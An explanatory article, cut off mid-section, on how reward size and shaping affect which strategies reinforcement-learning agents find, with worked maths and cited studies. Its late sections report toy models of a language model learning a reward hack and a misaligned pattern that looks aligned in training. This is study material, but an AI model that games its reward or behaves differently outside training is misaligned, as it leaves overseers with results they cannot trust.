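# Reward design for hard-exploration tasks: how reward size and shaping affect which strategies reinforcement learning agents learn

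## Background: rewards, policies and hard exploration

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical score for what it did, and the training method adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to train programs that play Go and control robots and industrial equipment, and more recently to train language models that solve mathematics and programming problems.

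Reward design means deciding what earns a reward and how large that reward is. This is difficult because training often doesn't end with the behaviour that scores highest. In many tasks, almost any behaviour earns a modest reward by chance, while a much larger reward requires a long chain of steps that random behaviour almost never completes. The sizes of those two rewards, and of any extra ones the designer adds along the way, affect whether the program ever learns the long chain.

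### The basic terms

The *agent* is the program that acts, and its *environment* is whatever it acts on. At each step the agent is in some *state*, the current situation, such as a board position, a screen image or the text written so far. It then takes an *action*. Its *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state, usually by giving each available action a probability. After each action, the agent receives a new state and a *reward*, a single number that can be zero or negative. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end, such as one game or one trip through a maze.

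The agent's objective is the *return*, the sum of the rewards from now until the episode ends, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. In an example from Murphy (2024), *Reinforcement Learning*, γ is 0.99 and a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the agent does slightly better by reaching it sooner. The discount can also be read as a 1 − γ chance that the episode ends at each step, which gives an agent with γ = 0.99 a horizon of roughly 100 steps.

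The *value* of a state is the average return a policy earns starting from that state. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy earns a higher average return.

### A corridor with two rewards

An example small enough to work through by hand shows most of the difficulty. An agent starts in a corridor and moves one step forward or back at a time. A coin worth 1 lies one step behind the start, and a prize worth 10 lies ten steps ahead. The episode ends when the agent picks up either one, or after ten steps. The agent therefore gets the prize only if it moves forward on all ten steps.

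In this example, the *easy strategy* is to step back and take the coin, and the *hard strategy* is to walk forward to the prize. In other tasks too, an easy strategy earns some reward within a few steps, and the agent is likely to find it by chance. A hard strategy requires many correct steps, effort or penalties before it earns a reward, but it earns more once the agent has mastered it.

An agent that moves at random picks up the coin in about 75% of episodes and gets nothing in about 25%. It reaches the prize in one of every 1,024 (2¹⁰) episodes. Osband, Doron and colleagues built the Deep Sea test environment on the same arithmetic in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

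### Two ways to learn

Value-based methods estimate how good each action is and then pick the best. The classic one is Q-learning. It keeps a number Q(s, a) for every state s and action a, an estimate of the return if the agent takes that action and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × ( r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and α is a step size. The term in brackets is the difference between the new estimate based on this step and the old estimate. While learning, the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but occasionally takes a random one.

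Suppose all the estimates in the corridor start at zero. The first time the agent steps on the coin, the estimate for "back" at the start goes up. When the agent first reaches the prize, only the estimate for the tenth forward step changes. The next successful walk also raises the estimate for the ninth step, the one after that raises the eighth, and so on, so it takes ten successful walks before "forward" at the start reflects the prize. Practical systems shorten this by replaying stored experience or by passing rewards back over several steps at once, but neither method helps until the agent has reached the prize at least once. Mathematicians have proved that Q-learning finds an optimal policy in any finite world, on conditions that include the agent trying every action in every state infinitely many times. In a hard-exploration task, relying on that guarantee would take too long to be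 practical.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy π has parameters θ, typically the weights of a neural network, and after the agent tries action a in state s the update is

θ ← θ + α × A(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s)

The last factor is the direction of change that makes action a more likely in state s. A(s, a) is the *advantage*, the average return after taking a in state s minus the policy's average return from that state. The update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Many versions train a second network, the critic, to estimate the policy's average return from each state.

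The advantage of an action depends on what the agent currently does afterwards. Without discounting, an agent that moves at random in the corridor earns 0.76 per episode on average. Stepping back at the start earns 1, an advantage of +0.24. Stepping forward and then continuing at random earns about 0.53, an advantage of −0.24. A policy gradient therefore starts, on average, by making the forward step less likely, even though the optimal policy begins with it. These advantages are correct, because stepping forward is the worse choice for an agent that then moves at random.

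### What makes exploration hard

A hard-exploration task is one in which random actions almost never reach the reward that matters. These tasks are hard partly because the reward is sparse, so most steps and often whole episodes give none. Devidze (2024) explains in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* that an agent receiving no reward has nothing to update on, so it keeps acting as before until it happens to find some.

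Each extra cell in the corridor halves a random agent's chance of reaching the prize, so a corridor of 20 cells would require about a million episodes per success. Long sequences also make it harder to learn from a success, since the agent has to work out which of its many actions contributed to the reward. In the corridor all ten actions contributed, but in most tasks some are irrelevant or even harmful.

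A reinforcement learning agent also produces its own training data. An image classifier trains on a fixed set of pictures, and the hard ones stay in the set however badly it does on them. The agent collects data only from the states its current policy reaches. Suppose early training cuts the chance of a forward step at the start from one half to one tenth. The agent then reaches the prize once in 5,120 episodes instead of once in 1,024. An update to a neural network rarely changes its behavior in only one state, and if the tendency to step back spreads to all ten cells, the rate falls to one in ten billion. This feedback can also help the agent. If it moves forward with probability 0.9 in every cell, it reaches the prize in 35% of its episodes and has plenty of successes to learn from.

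This is why a small reward near the start can be worse than none. Without the coin, training doesn't push an agent that has not yet found the prize in either direction, so the agent keeps its 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it. With the coin, training steadily reduces that chance toward zero while the average return rises from 0.76 to 1.

The best-known example is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, count about 70 basic decisions before the player reaches the first key. How hard the game still is depends on whether the method may reset it to earlier states during training. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, use a search that requires such resets and reach a mean score of 196,312, against 43,791 for the earlier method Go-Explore and 8,152 for a method that rewards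 the agent for novelty. None of the agents that Lintunen and Machado compared in October 2026 searches by resetting, and none clearly beats a human player at the game.

### Language models as agents

When the agent is a language model, the state is the question plus the text written so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and an episode is one complete answer. The reward usually comes only at the end. A checker compares the final result with a known solution, or runs the model's code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

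A widely used training method for this setting is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced as a variant of an older policy-gradient method. For each question the model writes a group of answers, 64 in their own training run. Something scores each answer (in their case a learned reward model, in much later work a plain checker), and the method compares the scores within the group:

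advantage of an answer = (its reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token in the answer then gets that same advantage. The group mean replaces the critic, which Shao and colleagues wanted to avoid because it is typically about as large as the model. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the policy and adds a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

If one answer in a group of eight is right, it gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each wrong answer gets about −0.38, so a rare success has a strong effect on the policy update. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *RePO* (2025) lists zero advantages as a limitation of GRPO both on problems that are too hard and on problems that are too easy, where all the answers are right. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) makes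 the related point that learning stagnates when the sampled answers are too similar.

The corridor's arithmetic also applies to language models. If a model solves a problem once in 1,024 attempts, a group of 64 attempts contains a correct answer only about 6% of the time, and the model learns nothing about that problem from the other 94% of groups. Language models usually avoid this because they don't start from random behaviour, so whether a problem counts as hard exploration depends on the policy that training starts from. The model that Shao and colleagues began with, for example, already solved 46.8% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, and reinforcement learning raised that to 51.7%.

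### Three questions about one reward

Suppose an engineer trains an agent in the corridor and it takes the coin every time. Whether training failed depends on which of three questions the engineer is asking: which policy is best under the reward function, which policy training finds, or which policy the designer wanted.

The coin may be the better choice, because the prize's reward arrives nine steps later and is therefore discounted more. At the start, the prize is worth 9.14 at γ = 0.99, 3.87 at γ = 0.9 and only 0.40 at γ = 0.7. The break-even point is at about γ = 0.77, and below it an agent that takes the coin has learned the optimal policy. Which policy is optimal depends on the environment, the rewards and the discount factor, not on the algorithm, the number of episodes or the agent's initial behavior.

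With γ = 0.99 the prize is clearly worth more, so the same behaviour means that training either missed the best policy or found it and lost it again. Luck now matters, as do the other factors that were irrelevant in the previous case. More episodes or a different starting policy might help.

The rewards may not reflect what the engineer wanted. For example, the engineer may have included the coin only to teach the agent to pick things up. Devidze retells a textbook example of a robot that earns reward for collecting garbage and could earn more by creating trash to collect later. That policy would be excellent under the robot's reward function, and better exploration would only help the robot find it sooner.

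A reward function ranks policies and also supplies the signal used to train the agent. As Devidze points out, countless reward functions can lead to the same optimal behaviour, but the choice among them strongly affects how fast an agent learns it. A designer can therefore add rewards to help the agent learn without changing the optimal behaviour. Potential-based shaping, which rewards progress, guarantees that the optimal behaviour stays the same. Without that guarantee, an extra reward that makes one strategy easier to find can also change which strategy is best.

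## How the reward ratio decides whether a costly strategy pays and is found

The *reward ratio* is the reward of the hard strategy divided by the reward of the easy one. In the corridor, the ratio is ten because the prize is worth ten times the coin. Raising the ratio always makes the hard strategy more worthwhile in principle, but it may not change the behavior of an agent that keeps taking the coin, because an agent learns only from rewards it has received.

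A single inequality determines whether a hard strategy has a higher net return than an easy one, and the answer can differ between a beginner and an expert.

### The break-even condition

Suppose the cheap strategy earns c at once and ends the episode. The costly strategy takes n steps, each of which costs k, and then pays R if the agent made no mistake, which happens with probability p. The costly strategy earns more on average when

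p γⁿ R − k (1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹) > c

The sum in the brackets equals (1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ). The formula includes the penalty for all n steps even when the attempt fails. Multiplying c, R and k by the same number changes nothing, so only the ratios between them matter here.

With γ = 0.99, n = 100, R = 1 and no step cost, discounting alone reduces the reward to 0.366. An agent that succeeds once in a hundred attempts can expect about 0.004 from the costly strategy, and an agent that succeeds 90% of the time can expect about 0.33. An easy reward of 0.1 is worth 27 times as much as the costly strategy to the first agent, but less than a third as much to the second. For any easy reward between about 0.004 and 0.33, which is a reward ratio between about 3 and 273, the costly strategy is worse than the easy reward while the agent is still learning it and better once the agent has mastered it.

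With the easy reward at 0.1, the two strategies break even at a success rate of 27%. If the agent has to get all 100 steps right and its mistakes are independent, it needs 98.7% accuracy per step to reach that rate and about 99.9% to reach 90%. At 95.5% accuracy it succeeds only 1% of the time, so an agent can be far better than random at every step and still earn more from the easy reward.

The lower end of the range depends on the discount and on how reliable the agent eventually becomes. The upper end depends on how good the agent is at the start and grows as 1/p. For an agent that chooses at random between two actions at each of the 100 steps, this end is above 10³⁰, so a designer can't get past it by making the final reward bigger.

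Step penalties make the early phase even harder. With k = 0.001, the discounted penalties over a full attempt total 0.063. The expert's expected return only falls from 0.33 to 0.27, but the beginner's falls from 0.004 to −0.06, which makes attempting the task worse than doing nothing, even when no easy reward is available. The agent has to succeed 17% of the time before an attempt is better than doing nothing.

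### Deep Sea: a cost of 0.0005 against a reward of 1

In Deep Sea, a test environment from Osband and colleagues, the agent starts in the top left corner of an N × N grid and drops one row per step, moving left or right, so an episode lasts N steps. Each move to the right carries a penalty of 0.01/N, and moves to the left carry none. An agent that moves right on every step receives a reward of 1 and ends with a return of 0.99, while one that always moves left avoids every penalty and ends with 0. The action that moves the agent right varies from cell to cell in a fixed random pattern, so the agent can't just repeat one action.

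The reward is 100 times the total penalty for reaching it, so an agent that knew the route would always take it. With N = 20, an agent that acts at random incurs a penalty of 0.0005 if its first move is right. It then reaches the reward only if it moves right 19 more times, which happens with probability 2⁻¹⁹, or once in 524,288 tries. The final reward would have to exceed 0.0005 × 524,288, or about 262, for the first move right to raise the agent's average return. With a reward of 1, the average policy-gradient update makes that move less likely. Moving right raises the average return only from the tenth move on, after nine moves right in a row, and a random agent gets that far in one of every 512 episodes.

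The required reward grows quickly with the grid size N. It is about 0.5 at N = 10, 1.7 at N = 12, and 113 billion at N = 50, so a reward of 1 is enough at N = 10 but not at N = 12.

These figures are averages over all possible episodes, but training uses only a sample of them. With a final reward of 1,000 at N = 20, the first move right is well worth its penalty on average. However, a random agent in a corridor of 20 cells reaches the reward only about once in a million episodes, so a run of 10,000 episodes has roughly a 1% chance of containing a success. In the other 99% of runs, the agent receives only the small penalties for moving right, so its updates are exactly the same as they would be with a final reward of 1 or none at all.

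In 2019, Osband and colleagues gave three agents 10,000 episodes each on grids from size 10 to size 50. The agents were A2C, a policy-gradient method with a critic; DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network; and Bootstrapped DQN. Bootstrapped DQN trains several value networks on different samples of the experience and follows one of them for a whole episode, so it explores in a consistent direction instead of switching direction at every step. A run succeeded if the agent's average shortfall from the optimal return dropped below 0.9 in fewer than the 2ᴺ episodes that random search would need. Only Bootstrapped DQN scored well, and because all three agents faced the same rewards, the difference came from how they explored. Its learning times grew steadily enough that the researchers expected it to handle grids larger than 50.

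### Cheap rewards that keep paying

The break-even condition above assumes that the agent can collect the easy reward only once. If it can collect c at every step, staying put is worth c / (1 − γ), or 100c at γ = 0.99. A single prize 100 steps away then has to be worth at least 273 times c, even for an agent that never makes a mistake. If the agent also receives the prize at every step after reaching it, the required ratio drops to 2.7, because both sides of the comparison are multiplied by 1 / (1 − γ). The easy reward interferes least when it is a coin that disappears once taken and doesn't end the episode. The agent can then collect the coin and still go on to the prize, losing only the time the detour takes.

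Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Competitive exploration in structured environments*, analyzed the case in which both rewards can be collected repeatedly. They study animal foraging, but their model forager is a simple reinforcement learner. It lives on a line of sites numbered 0 to d. Site 0 gives a reward of 1 per step, site d gives R per step, and the sites between them give nothing. The forager starts at site 0 and doesn't know about the far reward. At each step, with probability 1 − ε, it moves toward the best reward it has found so far, or stays put if it is already there. With probability ε, it moves to a random neighboring site. The exploration rate ε is fixed, and Wolfe and Plotkin calculated which value yields the most reward.

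Below a threshold ratio, the best exploration rate is zero, and the forager should never leave home. At the threshold, the best rate jumps to a positive value. The threshold R* has a simple form. Each step away from home costs 1 and each step at the far site pays R, so exploring at rate ε pays when R exceeds

(discounted time away from home) / (discounted time at the far site)

and R* is the lowest value of this fraction over all exploration rates. In the examples that Wolfe and Plotkin give, a ratio of 2.5 justifies exploring at a distance of 5 but not at a distance of 10, where a ratio of 5 does.

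Except at the shortest distances, the threshold R* rises faster than the distance d. It falls as the forager's horizon T = 1/(1 − γ) gets longer. Wolfe and Plotkin derive the rough approximation R* ≈ 2d / ln(T/d²). For a horizon of 100,000 steps, this gives about 2.9 at distance 10, 7.2 at distance 20 and 12.7 at distance 30.

A forager that already knew the way would need a much smaller reward ratio. With a horizon of 1,000 steps, walking ten sites is worthwhile if the far reward is just 1% larger than the near one. The rest of the threshold comes from having to find the reward with this particular exploration rule. After one exploratory step, the forager usually turns back. Even at a distance of 4, it has less than a 1% chance of reaching the far site before it returns home unless ε is above about 0.4. Because ε is fixed, a forager that explores enough to find the far reward also keeps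 wandering away from it afterwards. Wolfe and Plotkin point out that a rule that commits to longer trips may do better, so these thresholds depend on the exploration method as much as on the rewards.

They also prove that, at any distance of 2 or more, a very small amount of exploration is worse than none, however large R is. Reaching the far site takes at least d exploratory steps, so as ε approaches zero, the expected gain shrinks like ε^d, while the loss at home shrinks only in proportion to ε. A learner that started at ε = 0 and changed its exploration rate only in small steps that each increased its expected reward would stay at zero, even when a much higher rate would be best. Raising the reward ratio can therefore change the best exploration rate without moving such a learner away from zero.

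### What a reward of 0.01 does to shaping methods

Deep Sea and the foraging model both include an easy option by design. Devidze tested the effect of such an option directly by training agents in the same small worlds with and without a distracting reward of 0.01.

In CHAIN, the agent starts on a line of cells. The goal is 20 cells to the right and gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent pushes right there. In one version, a distractor cell 15 cells to the left gives a reward of 0.01 each time the agent moves left from it. Episodes last 40 steps, γ is 0.99, and 5% of the agent's moves go the wrong way. Ignoring those slips, the best policy earns about 150 times as much reward as the best use of the distractor.

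The distractor is still much easier to find. An agent that moves at random collects from it in about one of every 87 episodes, and from the goal in about one of every 1,470. On average, though, the goal contributes about eight times as much to the random agent's return, so the averages favor the costly strategy from the start, the opposite of Deep Sea at N = 20. A learning agent may still shift toward the distractor before it first reaches the goal, because a random agent will typically have collected from the distractor in about 17 episodes by then.

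Devidze compared the original reward with several ways of adding to it. Three of them learn an extra reward during training, using only the original reward as a guide:

- One builds on an earlier method called SORS. It fits an extra reward that ranks whole episodes in the same order as the original reward does. An episode that earned 0.01 ranks above an episode that earned nothing, and the size of the gap plays no role, so the learned reward ignores the reward ratio.
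- The other two pay more for actions that have a positive advantage under the original reward. They differ in how many steps ahead they look when judging the effect of the extra reward.

If the distractor is the only reward the agent has found, all three methods can learn to reward the agent for going to it. Devidze found that each method could fail or settle on a suboptimal policy when the distractor was present.

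Devidze's method, ExploRS, combines one of these learned rewards with a bonus for visiting rarely seen states. In the CHAIN experiments, the bonus is 1/√(1 + number of visits). Entering a new cell therefore earns a bonus of 1, which equals the goal's reward and is 100 times the distractor's. The bonus drops to 0.1 after 99 visits and reaches the distractor's 0.01 only after 9,999. The agent keeps moving past the distractor until it finds the goal, and the learned reward then helps it return. Over 20 runs, ExploRS did better on average than every alternative, with and without the distractor, and with both Q-learning and a basic policy-gradient method called REINFORCE. It also did better than either of its two parts alone.

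Devidze also proves a result about why the combination helps, for a simplified learner on a chain with one reward at its right-hand end and no distractor. The bounds below are for a chain with 20 cells to the right of the start and 40 to the left.

| Reward used in training | Steps needed to learn the optimal policy |
|---|---|
| Original reward only | at least 524,288 on average |
| With a learned reward | at least 524,288 on average |
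| With a visit bonus | 1,240 |
| With both | at most 62 |

The learned reward has no effect until the agent has succeeded once, so it can't shorten the search for that first success. The visit bonus leads the agent to its first success quickly, but the simplified learner then needs another pass through the chain for each cell it learns about. With both, the learner needs only one success.

The pattern held in two other worlds. ROOM is a small grid of four rooms, with the goal in the top right corner and the distractor in the bottom left room. ExploRS again did best there, with and without the distractor. In LineK, the agent has to pick up the one correct key out of ten and carry it to the goal. The distractor is a reward of 0.01 per step for being at the goal *without* the correct key, so the easy strategy skips the most difficult part of the hard one. ExploRS was again the best method, and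 the three methods that only learn an extra reward did worse than no shaping. A distractor worth one hundredth of the goal reward was enough to make some shaping methods hurt learning instead of helping it. These worlds are tiny, however, and Devidze lists tests in more complex ones as future work.

Larger test suites use the same kind of comparison. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes more than 50 worlds for groups of learning agents. Some are chemistry worlds built around cycles of reactions, which come in versions with and without distractor molecules.

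### Deceptive games

In a deceptive game, the rewards lead the player away from the best strategy. In *"Superstition" in the Network*, Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) trained A2C on four such games, five times each. They compared the results with those of planning programs that could look ahead by simulating the game.

DeceptiCoins is similar to the corridor. Two paths lead to the exit, and the agent can't switch after entering one. The near path has a few easy-to-reach coins, and the far path has more. A2C did well on the two smallest levels, though it took several times longer to learn the second. On the third and largest level, it settled on the near path and scored 2.0, while the best planner scored 4.0. The agent had to choose the right path only once, but to learn that the choice was better, it had to make many correct moves past coins it already knew how to collect.

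In Flower, the agent can keep collecting small rewards instead of waiting for larger ones. A flower is worth nothing as a seed and grows to be worth 10 points, and a new one starts growing after each harvest. The agent's score rose as it learned where the flowers were, then fell because it had found an efficient circuit and was picking them before they could grow. A2C averaged 229 points, compared with 605 for the best planner. Bontrager and colleagues suspect that some planners scored higher only because they collected flowers more slowly.

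In WaferThinMints, the agent earns a point for each of the first nine mints it eats, but eating a tenth ends the game with a 20-point penalty. A2C averaged −6.2, but its training ended before its performance had settled, so longer training might have helped.

The game Invest is the clearest example of the break-even condition. The agent can give points to three bankers, each of whom takes the points immediately and returns a larger number later. The last two columns show what these deals are worth at γ = 0.99, a common setting.

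| Banker | Takes | Returns | Delay (steps) | Present value of the return | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 3 | 5 | 30 | 3.70 | +0.70 |
| Red | 7 | 15 | 60 | 8.21 | +1.21 |
| Blue | 5 | 10 | 90 | 4.05 | −0.95 |

An agent with this discount factor is right to avoid the Blue banker, even though using Blue would double its money and raise its final score. But avoiding the Red banker is a mistake, because Red is the best deal of the three.

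Early in training, the agent bumped into all three bankers by accident and scored fairly well. It then learned that touching a banker lost it points, and its score dropped as it gave up Blue, then Red, then Green. Later it started using Green again. After paying, it ran to a far corner of the map, waited there and came back when the banker returned. The walk took about as long as the delay, so being in the corner predicted the payment, and the agent apparently learned to treat the corner as part of the cause. All five runs ended with this routine and with the Red banker still unused, averaging 70 points against 190 for the best planner.

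## How policy-gradient training drops a strategy it has not yet mastered

In Invest, A2C stopped choosing the Red banker even though Red was the best deal in the game. Policy-gradient methods are prone to dropping good strategies in this way because the update to an action depends on both how often the agent currently chooses it and how much reward it brings. An agent rarely tries a strategy it has not mastered and usually fails when it does, so both factors work against it.

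### The softmax update

A policy usually turns scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function. Each action i has a score zᵢ, and its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over all actions j. In a task with a single decision, where action j pays rⱼ, the average reward is J = Σ pⱼ rⱼ. Raising zᵢ slightly increases pᵢ at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and lowers every other pⱼ at the rate pᵢ pⱼ. Adding up the effects on J gives

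∂J/∂zᵢ = pᵢ (rᵢ − J)

The term in brackets is the action's advantage. Each update therefore changes an action's score by the product of the step size, the action's probability and its advantage.

Suppose an agent can idle, take an easy reward of 0.3, or try for a harder reward of 1. It currently tries for the harder reward 1% of the time, and its average reward is 0.10.

| Action | Reward | Probability | Advantage | Change in score |
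|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0.69 | −0.10 | −0.069 |
| Cheap | 0.3 | 0.30 | +0.20 | +0.060 |
| Costly | 1 | 0.01 | +0.90 | +0.009 |

The harder action has by far the largest advantage, but its score grows less than a sixth as fast as the easier action's. For the two scores to grow at the same rate, the harder action's reward would have to be about 4.95, more than 16 times the easier action's reward.

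With a step size of 1, the easy action reaches a probability of 90% after about 30 updates. The hard action's score rises throughout, but the easy action's score rises faster for a while, so the hard action's probability dips to about 0.87% before it overtakes the easy action after about 200 updates. If the hard action starts at 0.1% instead of 1%, its probability falls below 0.01%, and it needs about 21,000 updates to overtake, roughly a hundred times as many.

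### Choosing a strategy while still learning it

In the example above, the costly action pays 1 every time. An agent that is still learning a strategy often fails at it, and it improves only by practicing. A small model, made up for illustration and not taken from the literature, adds this. Let q be the chance that the agent chooses the costly strategy, s its success rate when it does, R the reward for success and c the cheap reward. The average reward is

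J = q·s·R + (1 − q)·c

and its slopes are

∂J/∂q = s·R − c  and  ∂J/∂s = q·R

The first slope is negative whenever s·R is below c, so training makes the agent choose the costly strategy less often. The second slope is always positive but proportional to q, so the agent learns the strategy more slowly as it chooses it less. The outcome depends on whether s reaches the break-even point c/R before q becomes too small for the agent to keep practicing.

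With s = 0.1 and c = 0.3, the costly strategy breaks even at R = 3. Below that, raising R still helps because it lowers the success rate the agent has to reach and makes the agent improve faster. The table gives the lowest value q reaches when the agent starts at q = 0.5 with c = 0.3. It assumes that q and s each come from a separate two-option softmax, and that training follows the exact gradient with the same step size for both.

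| Starting success rate | R | s·R at the start | Lowest q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.1 | 33% |
| 10% | 2 | 0.2 | 48% |
| 10% | 4 | 0.4 | 50% (never falls) |
| 1% | 1 | 0.01 | about 4 in a trillion |
| 1% | 3 | 0.03 | 0.25% |
| 1% | 10 | 0.1 | 37% |

At a 10% success rate, even R = 1 causes only a temporary dip. At a 1% success rate, the same reward makes the costly strategy all but disappear. The exact gradient would eventually bring it back, but an agent that learns from its own attempts would never try the strategy again in any realistic amount of training. The lowest point depends only on the starting values and the ratio R/c, so multiplying both rewards by ten speeds up the process but leaves the lowest point unchanged.

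The model includes a pessimistic assumption that the agent learns nothing useful from its other behavior. A neural network may transfer skills between tasks, but progress on one task can also stall progress on others, a pattern called ray interference.

### Exact gradients recover, but samples may not

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prove in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that the recovery in the three-action example is general. They consider a policy that mixes any number of fixed strategies with softmax weights. If training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps, the weight of every strategy that earns less reward than the best one goes to zero. They note that this result also follows from *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), which shows that the shortfall from the best reward shrinks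 in proportion to 1/t after t updates, with a constant that depends on the starting policy. Because the constant can differ between runs, the guarantee covers both the run that takes 200 updates and the run that takes 21,000.

Barzdukas and colleagues also show that when two strategies share the highest reward, the one that starts out more likely becomes increasingly likely relative to the other. Both have the same advantage A, so the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, p₁/p₂, changes at the rate (p₁ − p₂)·A, which is positive as long as the first strategy is more likely.

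Real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of attempts. If the agent takes the hard action in 1% of attempts, about 92% of groups of eight won't contain it. When the method subtracts the group mean from each reward, as GRPO does, the score of an action missing from the group doesn't change. The easy action's score still rises in those groups if some attempts use it and others do nothing. All of the hard action's expected gain comes from the few groups in which it appears, and a run can go a long time without one.

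Even so, the simplest sampled method doesn't get stuck forever. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proved that in a *bandit*, a task with a single decision and random rewards, the method reaches the best action with probability 1 if the step size is small enough. *Small steps no more* (2025) extended the proof to any constant step size, provided that no two actions have the same average reward. Because the update includes a probability factor, an action's updates shrink as its probability approaches 100%. The total probability of all other actions therefore can't fall faster than in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit, so the agent never permanently stops trying other actions.

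Recovery may take a very long time, though. If the remaining probability shrinks like 1/t, the agent tries other actions about as many times between update 1,000 and update 1,000,000 as it did in the first 1,000 updates. The theorem guarantees recovery only in the limit, so a training run of any practical length can still end on the easy action.

The *natural* policy gradient removes the probability factor, so with exact gradients each score changes by its advantage alone. In the three-action example, the costly action would then overtake the cheap one after about 5 updates instead of 200. But with sampled attempts, removing the factor also removes the protection it gives. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) proved that some sampled updates have a nonzero probability of making the agent choose worse actions forever. *Small steps no more* attributes the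 failures of the natural gradient and similar methods to committing to one action before trying the others enough.

The step size matters for the same reason. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) measures performance by *regret*, the total reward an agent loses by not always choosing the best action. Its guarantee that regret stays low requires a step size that shrinks with the square of the gap between the best reward and the next best. If the harder action gives a reward of 1, raising the easier action's reward from 0.3 to 0.9 narrows the gap from 0.7 to 0.1. The permitted step size then falls by a factor of 49, which makes training slower as well as riskier.

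The same problem appeared in experiments on tasks with many steps. In *The Cliff of Overcommitment with Policy Gradient Step Sizes*, Jordan, Neumann and colleagues (2024) placed an agent on a square with two goals, a near one with a reward of 1 and a far one with a reward of 10. Each step reduced the total reward by 0.01, and the far goal took only about eight more steps to reach, so it was clearly the better choice. They ran REINFORCE with 800 random step sizes between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁴, for up to 100,000 episodes each.

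Step sizes below the best one usually led to a good policy, but more slowly. With larger step sizes, training took much longer and often failed, because the policy became nearly deterministic before it had found the far goal and then stayed on a plateau. Some runs with large steps succeeded quickly because the policy happened to settle on the far goal first. Others found a near-optimal policy and later got worse. PPO, a more widely used policy-gradient method, had the same weakness. Settling too early doesn't explain every failure, since some neural-network policies failed even with small steps.

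*Analysis of an Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (Garg, 2021) presents an estimator meant to escape such plateaus. It uses errors in the critic and random noise in the rewards to push a policy away from near-certainty. In bandits and several control tasks, it escaped from bad starting policies faster than the standard estimator. But neither estimator solved a hard-exploration task, a chain where a random policy explores poorly, within 300 episodes.

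### Geodesic's toy models

In 2026, the research group Geodesic published small simulations that show how much the outcome depends on the starting policy and on chance. The simulations use a softmax policy with three options and compare the exact gradient with RLOO, a sampled method that compares each attempt with the others in its group. With only one update per batch, RLOO is equivalent to GRPO without the division by the standard deviation.

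In Geodesic's first model, two options pay the same and the third pays less. With exact gradients, whichever of the two good options starts out more likely ends up dominating, a result Geodesic credits Barzdukas and colleagues with proving first. With sampling, runs that start with the two good options equally likely end with different probabilities for them. If one option appears more often by chance in the first few groups, its probability rises, so it appears more often in later groups. Larger batches and smaller steps reduce this variation between runs because they bring the sampled update closer to the exact one.

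The second model has unequal rewards. A language model can solve 80% of its tasks honestly, for an average reward of 0.8. It can also use a hack, a trick that earns the reward without doing the task, which works every time and gives a reward of 1. Here, the option that training tends to miss is the hack, which the designer wants it to miss. If the honest and hacking options start out equally likely, exact training learns the hack. If the hack starts out rare enough, training first learns the honest solution and can stay with it for a long time. It eventually switches to the hack because the hack's average reward is higher.

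With small batches and large steps, runs from the same starting policy are split between the two solutions after the same number of updates. Even starting policies that would have kept to the honest solution for the whole run under exact gradients sometimes produce a hack early and then learn it. A low starting probability can therefore delay a highly rewarded behavior, wanted or unwanted, but it can't rule it out.

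The third model applies the same mathematics to the reasons behind a model's behavior. Training selects among three internal patterns: an ineffective one that usually fails, an aligned one that usually succeeds, and a misaligned one that succeeds just as often in training but behaves differently elsewhere. Geodesic ran it with three starting mixes of the aligned and misaligned patterns. The training curves were indistinguishable, but only the run that started with more of the aligned pattern performed well outside training.

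Geodesic stresses that these models don't prove that large language models learn this way. Barzdukas and colleagues found some evidence, in an artificial setting, that language models can. They fine-tuned a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, to imitate two characters answering multiple-choice questions. "Alice" answers questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. After fine-tuning, the model answered as each character about half the time.

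They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on 480 questions labeled A, with a reward for correct answers. The model learned to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%, and its accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero, even though the questions differed only in their labels. Training on B questions instead had the opposite effect. In both cases, reinforcement learning changed which character the model used but left each character's behavior largely unchanged. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) similarly models GRPO as natural selection among a language model's recurring ways of reasoning.

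### When guessing displaces reasoning

A language model can answer a question directly or use the harder strategy of reasoning first. Reasoning takes hundreds or thousands of tokens, any of which can be wrong, and a reward for the final answer is just as large for a lucky guess as for a correct answer reached by reasoning.

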